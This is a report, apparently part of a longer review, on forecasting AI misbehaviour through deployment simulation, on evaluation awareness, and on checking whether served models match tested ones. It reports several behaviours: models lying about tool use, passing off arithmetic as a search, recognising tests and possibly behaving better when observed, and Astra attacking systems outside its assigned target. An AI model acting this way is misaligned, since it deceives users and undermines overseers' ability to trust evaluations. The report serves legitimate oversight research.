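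Williams and colleagues tested this comparison formally. Their simplest rival forecast was that each behaviour would be exactly as common with the new model as with the old one. If a forecast is q, and the graders later flag K replies out of N, its score is

−[K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. Simulation scored better than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test for an improvement gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

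Some of the individual forecasts show why the average came out level. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
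| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. But the scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, and the poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking cancelled out the gain. Simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It did so in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed less, which is unsurprising because "no change" was nearly right for those.

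Emotional reliance, the category closest to the GPT-4o affair, covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot. Its observed rate was three times the forecast, so a grader for the behaviour and a representative sample of prompts were not enough to predict its rise.

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It then found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting them improved the results of both. The paper gives results for all three stages.

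| Stage | p-value against the old rate | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the rivals' figures | 0.66 | 0.047 |

To its credit, the team published all this and says that the last row is not a confirmatory result. Only the first row tests forecasts made before the release, and in that row simulation had no statistically significant advantage over either alternative. For GPT-5.4, simulation probably predicts rates better than difficult prompts do, but nobody has shown that it is better overall than assuming no change.

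A matching forecast also means only that the same grader flagged similar shares of simulated and real replies. If the grader misses half the cases of some behaviour in both, a forecast that matches the measured rate will still be half the true rate. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier system cards. But it supplied the conversations, the model and the graders, and outsiders cannot rerun the comparison on the same data.

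### The largest miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which means passing off browser arithmetic as a search. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The forecast implied an 85% fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

An error like this can come from the simulated environment, which may differ from the real product, or from the prefixes, since people may use a new model differently from the old one. The team separated the two by running an extra simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

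r_c(5.4 → 5.2) / r_c(5.4) = [r_c(5.4 → 5.2) / r_c(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r_c(5.4 → 5.4) / r_c(5.4)]

The first bracket is the prefix error. It compares two rates for the same model in the same simulated environment, with prefixes from different sources. The second bracket is the environment error. It compares the model's rate in the simulation with its rate in the real product, with prefixes from the same source. The two errors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

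With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. So for calculator hacking, the prefixes can explain a factor of 2.5 at most, and the environment must account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was sampling software that differed from the version serving real users, and they say they have since fixed it. That would be encouraging for the method, because a company can repair its software more easily than it can foresee how people will use a new model. The diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed until a later set of forecasts proves accurate. OpenAI notes that occasional errors of this size make it hard to know whether a large predicted increase is real.

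Drift would remain a problem even with better software. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during the same weeks. For the biggest changes, the switch of model mattered more than the weekly variation. The team had drawn its prefixes from a long period to get a broad sample, but now thinks the most recent conversations would have been a better choice.

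### New behaviours and rare ones

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, before OpenAI was tracking it. When the team later ran its automated audit on a simulation of that release, the audit detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. This is the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knows of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, and it was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of how well the audit would detect subtler misbehaviour.

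For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at or above about 2.9 cases per 100,000 replies, and its audit of real conversations found none. The threshold follows from the sample size, because at that rate 700,000 conversations should contain about 20 cases, with only about a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10. The team assumed that its audit never misses a behaviour that appears 10 times or more. Confirming the prediction depends mostly on this assumption, which a single retrospective success does not establish.

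OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. That threshold is high for the worst failures, because a failure at that rate would happen 2,500 times a week if 500 million users each sent one message a week.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, and only in those about one subject, which make up one conversation in 1,000. Within that subject, the failure happens once in 10,000 conversations. Simulating 100,000 of them would produce about 10 failures, and dividing that rate by 1,000 would give the overall rate. But it is hard to know which subject to choose. If the failure depends on a feature that the old model did not have, there may be no suitable prefixes. OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests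 for such failures.

### Whether models can tell they are in a test

To find out whether simulated conversations look like tests to a model, the team collected GPT-5.2's replies from real use, simulation and six groups of conventional tests. The tests included SWE-bench, the AIME mathematics competition, a set of scheming tests that give a model the chance to deceive or sabotage, and a set that gives it the chance to exploit flaws in the scoring. A separate run of GPT-5.2 then read each complete record and judged whether it came from real use or an evaluation.

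This detector classed 98.9% to 100% of the trajectories in each group of tests as tests, along with 5.38% of the real traffic and 5.12% of the simulated traffic. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any thoughts about how it would be graded or overseen, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

| Source of trajectories | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
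|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Scoring-flaw tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

On all three measures, simulated conversations were far closer to real use than the alignment tests were. The detector's reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Its false alarms on real traffic often came from people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

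A recognisable test can still give a valid result. The detector was asked directly about a finished trajectory, which measures what GPT-5.2 can work out when prompted. This does not show that the model thought about being tested while doing the task, or that it would have acted differently if it had. AIME problems are unmistakably exam questions, but the model hardly ever reasoned about oversight while solving them, and the correct answer is the same whether or not anyone is marking it. Recognition is a much greater concern in tests of honesty or obedience, where a model could choose to behave well because it thinks it is being observed.

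To prove that a model's belief about being tested affects its behaviour, researchers would have to change that belief, keep the task the same and see whether the behaviour changed. The experiment did not do this, but monitors read the model's reasoning and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much thoughts about oversight had influenced each decision. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the scoring-flaw tests and 0.08 in real use. These scores suggest an effect, but they are interpretations of written reasoning and cannot establish cause, as OpenAI says of a similar measure in the Astra system card.

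Test awareness also varies widely between tests, which the averages don't show. One scheming dataset, which gives the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 trajectories. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 43.7% of that dataset's trajectories, but never did in eight of the other 14 scheming datasets. A single correction for all alignment tests would therefore be too broad, and a developer would do better to report awareness separately for each test.

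Awareness of being tested could make a model look worse as well as better. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked open-source projects outside its assigned target. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes it spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the victims are fake, the test exaggerates the danger. But a mistaken belief that a real environment is a test can also cause harm. The institute notes that, in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task.

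Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Apollo had only a few days for its tests, and in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated.

### Simulating coding agents

A model can write a new chat reply from the text of a conversation alone, but a coding agent's next step also depends on files, servers and websites that may have changed since the original session. If a developer let an unreleased model act on live systems, the model could cause the damage that simulation is meant to predict.

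Working with about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI staff using Codex, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. To make these responses realistic, they gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A judge model then compared a real ending with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

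Two of OpenAI's system cards report somewhat lower figures on this measure. The simulated ending won 47.5% of comparisons in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and 42.6% in the card for Astra. OpenAI used a newer model as the judge for Astra, so the lower figure may reflect a better judge rather than a worse simulation.

In the Astra simulation, metagaming was almost equally common in simulated and real traffic, but explicit awareness of being tested was more common in the simulation. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of simulated trajectories and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8% of the same tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that several different models produced the original traffic, so the comparison is imperfect.

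OpenAI cites the simulation as part of its evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Out of 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 for severe misbehaviour with Astra and 73 with Sol, a reduction of 53%. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, the reduction was 57%. So the awareness Astra expressed in its reasoning does not seem to explain the improvement, but unexpressed awareness still could. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

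When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on internal tasks, the rates of misbehaviour came close to the real ones, which is evidence that the simulated environment was realistic. But none of these agent results has yet been tested as a forecast of behaviour in public use.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI began publishing estimates of this kind in its system cards while the research was still under way, starting with a pilot in the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. The biases were visible because GPT-5.4 misbehaved at different rates in simulation and in production on the same kind of conversations.

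OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) deals with these biases by comparing two simulations. OpenAI had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 reply to prefixes from GPT-5.5 conversations and reported the difference between them. The simulation's error largely cancels in this comparison, but only if it distorts both models in the same way. Harassment in the earlier study shows how this can help. The simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the observed rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's observed rate by the simulated change gives a forecast for GPT-5.4 of 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6, or about 54. This is much closer to the observed rate than 36.5 was, but it still predicts a fall when the rate actually rose.

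In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecasts about the same amount of disallowed content overall as with GPT-5.5. Two of the forecast changes are statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not adjust for testing many categories. With 10 categories and no real changes, about one would pass that threshold by chance.

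The card also gives a median simulation error of a factor of 1.2, which is not directly comparable with the 1.5 in the earlier research. The 1.2 comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so it covers only the environment error and excludes any change in how people use the new model.

OpenAI could not tell how accurate its forecasts for GPT-5.5 had been, because it had changed its simulation software so much since making them that the rates it now measured in production were no longer comparable. It said it would prioritize making such checks possible in future. Among the releases discussed here, GPT-5.4 is therefore the only one whose registered forecasts OpenAI has checked against real use. Other developers would have to run the same exercise on their own traffic to show that the method works outside ChatGPT. A company that expects to improve its software between releases can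 keep the check possible by saving a working copy of the old grading procedure and running it again on the new model's conversations.

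## Whether the system tested is the system being served

Even a sound test result describes a deployed system only if the developer serves what it tested. The model's name is weak evidence of this, because a developer can change much of the system and keep the name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offered a model called deepseek-chat for nineteen months, and Abraham and Bucknall document that the name referred to ten successive releases in that time. DeepSeek listed those changes in its release notes, but companies do not announce every change, and some changes are accidents that the company takes weeks to notice.

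### What can change behind a name

| Part of the system | How a change can alter behaviour |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Further training can alter replies on any subject, including subjects absent from the new training data. |
| Numerical precision | Storing the weights with fewer digits (quantization) saves money but shifts the probability of each word, and one different word can send a long reply in another direction. |
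| System instructions | Hidden text placed before the conversation can change the model's tone, what it refuses and which subjects it raises. |
| Filters | A stricter filter blocks replies that users would otherwise have received, and a looser one lets more through. |
| Retrieval | Different documents added to a request give the model different facts, or different errors, to repeat. |
| Routing | A request may reach another model, or a server with other settings. |
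| Tools | An agent with a new tool can take actions that were impossible in the test, and an agent that loses its search tool may guess instead. |

Changes to a model's weights are hard to confine to one subject. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained a Llama model further on computer code, and a statistical test detected a change in how it continued Wikipedia passages. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues from a proof and experiments that tests of a model's visible replies cannot reliably show whether it will still behave as intended after an update. Safety results from before an update are therefore poor evidence about the updated model.

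Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok responded to users on the social network X under altered system instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

Companies that host other companies' models add further differences. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to GPT-5 models by default, but OpenAI's own service does not apply the same filters. Together AI says it serves gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, in a compact 4-bit format. Groq serves the same weights but does not disclose the precision it uses.

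### Silent updates and the chain of custody

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience, without a public disclosure that links it to a named version and a date. A silent update may be harmless, or even an improvement, but readers of the old test results can't know that the results may be out of date.

A chain of custody is evidence that links the system in a published evaluation to the system being served. Abraham and Bucknall count a chain as established when three conditions hold:

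1. The evaluation gives a unique identifier for the artefact that the developer tested.
2. Outsiders can still request that artefact through the developer's API, the interface by which other software sends requests to a model.
3. The evaluation describes its method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

With all three, an outsider could rerun the evaluation on the version now available and compare the results. But the identifier in an API response is only the developer's statement about what produced it. No public information confirms that the weights, instructions and filters behind the response match those evaluated. For this reason, Abraham and Bucknall also look for a "round trip", a way for an outsider to trace a response back to the evaluation of the exact version that produced it.

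### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their scorecard has 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, retirement notices and safety evaluations. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. They scored seven hosts on a separate set of four questions. Six hosts scored three, and Fireworks AI scored two.

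The individual answers are more useful than the total, which is a rough measure because it combines different kinds of things. For example, a company earns points for giving long notice before it retires a model, even though this has no bearing on whether it serves the version it tested.

| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that fixes one version | 5 |
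| Lists which version each general model name currently refers to | 2 |
| Identifies the exact version tested in its safety evaluation | 1 |
| Lets an outsider trace a response to the evaluation of the served version | 0 |

OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is typical. It gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which of the dated versions in the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. Anthropic is the only company that identifies the tested version, and it does so incompletely. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says it ran the evaluations on the final released version, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

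One rater did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores. The co-author did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. The zeros are more reliable than the totals, because the team searched documentation, archived pages and system-card appendices for counterexamples before accepting a zero.

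A lack of public proof that the tested and served systems match is not evidence that they differ. A company may serve exactly what it tested and give outsiders no way to confirm it. Abraham and Bucknall likewise say that their scores measure disclosure and do not imply misconduct.

Terms of service may hinder outsiders who want to check for themselves. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere does so explicitly. The other five forbid using the service to build competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Academics with no competing product are probably at less risk, although the wording may still deter some.

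Better identifiers are technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from the deployment's contents that changes whenever they do. It also keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can later request the identical version, though the evaluator still relies on Replicate to run it.

### Variation that outsiders cannot explain

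A separate ICML 2026 study, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reached a similar result with a partly different test. It reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts), and none met its full criterion for a chain of custody. Among other things, providers must state clearly which changes in behaviour lead them to retest or to narrow their earlier safety claims.

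The study also ran four small probes of deployed models and found that observable behaviour varied across response types, endpoints, languages and time. The first looked at replies that steer a user towards safety without refusing, which a test that counts only refusals would misclassify. The second compared endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve a model) for DeepSeek V3. The third compared languages within a single deployment, and the fourth repeated the same requests for 30 days with the randomness in the model's replies turned off.

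None of this variation could be traced to a cause. If two endpoints for DeepSeek V3 behave differently, one host may have quantized the weights, added a filter or inserted instructions, or both may differ from the version that DeepSeek tested. To find out which explanation is right, an investigator would need to change one part of the system while keeping the rest fixed, but the public identifiers do not fix any part. The probes are good evidence that variation exists, but they do not show that a safety evaluation was wrong.

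*The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes different behaviour under one model name on two serving routes. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged instructions. No refusal on the other route cited such a rule. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have supplied it, and a customer cannot tell which.

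### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic has published measurements of one case in which its deployed system differed from the model it meant to serve. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025. The model names did not change, and Anthropic had not intended to change the models.

The best-documented fault was in routing. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming, much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the peak was 0.18%.

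About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted was much lower, but active users send many requests. If 1% of requests were misrouted independently, a user who sent 36 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual errors clustered, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore had a far worse experience than average.

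The other two faults date from August 25 and 26. A misconfiguration made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. A change to the code that selects each next word exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes dropped the most probable word from consideration. Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It does not say what share of requests either fault affected.

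Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the degradation that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and because the company had relied too much on noisy tests. Noise could easily hide a routing fault. Suppose, for illustration, that misrouted requests fail 10 percentage points more often than others. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 1.6 points, and if 0.8% are, it falls by 0.08 points. On a 500-question test with a score near 70%, the standard error from chance alone is about 2 points, larger than either fall. A test run on a correctly configured server would show no fall.

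Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. The reports they did have were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day.

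Anthropic announced on September 12, in its status notice *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and deployed mitigations. It published the full account on September 17, 43 days after the first fault began. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and it said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The second change matters more, because even a sensitive test cannot detect a routing fault if its requests never pass through the faulty route.

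### How to compare two endpoints from outside

An outsider can test whether two endpoints behave alike without seeing inside either. A single pair of replies is not enough, since a model normally chooses its words partly at random and gives different replies to the same prompt. The tester has to compare distributions of replies, which takes a two-sample test:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and settings, and send each prompt several times to endpoints A and B.
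2. Measure how similar the replies are, for example by the share of positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or fragment of a word).
3. Calculate D = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).
4. Pool the replies to each prompt, reassign them at random to "A" and "B", and recalculate D. Repeating this many times gives the values that chance alone would produce.
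5. Conclude that the endpoints differ if the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values. This sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

If replies agree at 40% of positions within each endpoint but only 28% between them, D is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.28, or 0.24. If the endpoints serve the same distribution, D should be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues used a test of this kind with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies per prompt. Its median power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% for models they had quantized or watermarked. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, only one or two would be expected to differ by chance.

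A difference in distribution is not necessarily a different model. Honest hosts choose different sampling settings and default instructions, and a sensitive test will detect those as well. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to ignore such choices and detect only a host that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The tester needs a local copy of the claimed model, which calculates how surprising each returned reply is:

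z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that point under the claimed model, and σₜ² is the variance. A high z means the claimed model would be unlikely to write that reply. Sampling settings tend to shift the scores of all the replies together, so the method first adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, until the scores sum to nearly zero. It then counts the replies that still have z above 3. The alarm threshold is the strictest result from running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

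The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 real endpoints that appeared to serve the claimed model. To measure the test's power to detect substitution, the researchers mixed real replies from substitute models with replies from the claimed model. The table gives the chance of detection with 200 requests.

| Claimed model and secret substitute | Longest reply | 5% of requests replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
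|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the older Qwen3.6-27B | 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| The same pair | 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same pair, substitute served by its developer | 400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, replaced by Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 tokens | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| The same pair | 400 tokens | 95% | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, the older Qwen model was usually detectable through one host and almost undetectable through another. A passed test therefore does not rule out a substitute, and the settings a substitute runs under can affect detection as much as its weights do.

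Under the same calibration, neither the test by Gao and colleagues nor the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) detected any of the 10% substitutions in short replies. The second test checks whether each API reply ranks evenly among many replies from a local copy. The comparison used adapted versions of both tests and is somewhat unfair to them because they test for any difference. Which test is better depends on the claim being checked. *API-TAIL* treats a hidden change to the system instructions as legitimate variation, but the same change could be a silent update under Abraham and Bucknall's definition.

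### Checking the developer itself

Outsiders do not have the weights of closed models such as Claude, so they must use the developer's API as the reference. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this reference to test relays, which resell access to other companies' models. They repeatedly ask the relay and the developer's API to pick a letter, number or colour, and compare how often each option comes up. An audit takes 250 requests to the relay and costs less than five cents for the models they priced. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which of several equivalent tools the model picks.

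Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a failed test cannot distinguish a substituted model from added instructions, retrieval or tools. A relay could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. These methods also assume the official API is correct, which is a bigger limitation when checking whether a developer serves what it tested. A developer could provide a reference for checking its API by publishing, with each evaluation, a large sample of the tested version's replies to ordinary prompts.

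Without such a sample, outsiders can still compare an endpoint with its own past. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the next-token probabilities that some APIs return, which can reveal changes as small as one step of further training. The team reported a change only when its measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. A 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high, since even a daily test would raise about 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged endpoint.

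They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the companies about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method does not distinguish a new model from new server software, so the causes of the 37 changes in output are unknown.

Most APIs do not return these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without them by using prompts on which two next tokens are almost exactly tied, so that a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. Given one altered and one unaltered model, their method scores the altered one as more suspicious about 90% of the time. Hourly checks cost roughly $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, the method identified lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One matched an entry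 in Together AI's public change log, which recorded that requests for an old Mistral model now went to an entirely different model.

That match was possible only because the host had published a dated record. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring such records for any change to instructions, filters, retrieval, routing or tools. A company would also have to update its documentation after a measured drift in behaviour, and evaluate the system again after a large shift in capability or refusals. They do not set the thresholds, and they warn that companies might keep behaviour steady on the reference prompts while it drifts elsewhere. Rotating the prompts, or letting qualified outsiders hold private ones, would reduce that risk.

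## What production logs leave out and how to correct for it

Once a system is in use, its developer can estimate how often a behaviour occurs from production logs instead of forecasting it, by counting the cases and dividing by the number of conversations. But some conversations are never logged, others are deleted within weeks, and the grader that searches the rest makes mistakes. Statistical methods can correct for some of these gaps and errors, but not for a kind of conversation that the sample omits entirely.

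### Which conversations reach the sample

Williams and colleagues excluded enterprise accounts, temporary chats, API use, Codex, OpenAI's own employees, and conversations with attachments, which their software could not process. They used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, a permission users can withdraw in their settings. They also looked only at the "Thinking" versions of each model. They do not say what share of traffic remained.

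The sampling dates also matter. For GPT-5.4, the team measured rates in conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026, starting a week after the release. This delay gives usage time to settle into a normal pattern, but it would have missed the GPT-4o sycophancy episode, because OpenAI began withdrawing that update after three days.

The omitted conversations could easily differ from the rest. Someone who wants to talk about a crime or a suicidal thought may choose a temporary chat for that reason. Some failures, such as inventing the contents of an attached file, can occur only in conversations with attachments. Businesses that use the API write their own system instructions and connect their own tools, so their users may see failures that ChatGPT users don't, and vice versa. Calculator hacking, for instance, requires a browser tool.

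Developers also lack records of much of the use that happens outside their own servers. When somebody uses gpt-oss-120b through Together AI or Groq, the conversation runs on the host's servers, and when somebody downloads the weights and runs the model at home, no company has a log.

### How long developers keep conversations

A developer can analyse only the conversations it still has. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* set out the rules for ChatGPT, and OpenAI publishes separate terms for its API. The equivalent documents for Claude are Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, for consumers, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, for businesses. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds stricter rules for its most capable models, such as Fable and Mythos. These were the terms in late 2026:

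| Kind of use | Usual retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Copies already separated from the account; legal or security needs |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes | Chats that the user decides to save |
| OpenAI API, abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can keep their content out of these logs |
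| Claude, consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Zero-retention agreements; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Claude Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days, including on other companies' clouds | A temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers |

The conversations that are kept longest are an unrepresentative sample. Anthropic normally deletes API conversations within 30 days, but it can keep those its automated systems flag for two years and those users send in as feedback for five. A researcher looking at API conversations from a year ago would therefore see mostly flagged exchanges and user feedback. Anthropic may also keep the safety scores of flagged conversations for seven years. After two years, it could still count the flags but would often lack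 the text needed to check whether they were correct.

### Monitoring without access to the text

Under zero data retention, a developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing a request. Automated checks can still examine each request as it passes, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that they miss risks that only become visible over several interactions, such as repeated attempts to get round a safeguard, or an agent that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same argument about misuse spread over many sessions and accounts.

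Anthropic introduced mandatory 30-day retention with Fable 5. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected this to be unpopular and thought it could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, in which an automated system searches for patterns in data that stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts.

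These systems should detect misuse that single-request checks miss, and they protect confidential material, but they are less helpful for measuring how often misuse occurs. A developer that cannot read the flagged conversations can count alerts but cannot tell how many are false. Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives, but under its new system that reviewer can be the customer's employee. The developer would have to collect those reviewers' findings from its customers before it could calculate a rate of misuse from its alerts.

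### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose a developer can analyse 60% of its traffic, and some behaviour occurs there in 20 of every 100,000 conversations. In the missing 40%, it occurs in 60 of every 100,000. The overall rate is

(0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 60) = 36 per 100,000

A random sample of the analysed part, however large, will give an estimate near 20 per 100,000. A sample of 25,000 conversations would contain about five cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 47 per 100,000, which happens to include the true overall rate. A sample of 10 million would contain about 2,000 cases and narrow the interval to between 19 and 21, but it would still estimate the rate in the analysed part rather than the overall rate.

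The only real cure is to measure some of the missing part, for example by asking a random selection of business customers for permission to grade some of their traffic. Failing that, the developer can work out how much the missing part could matter. If w is the analysed share and the behaviour is k times as common in the rest, then

overall rate = analysed rate × [w + (1 − w) × k]

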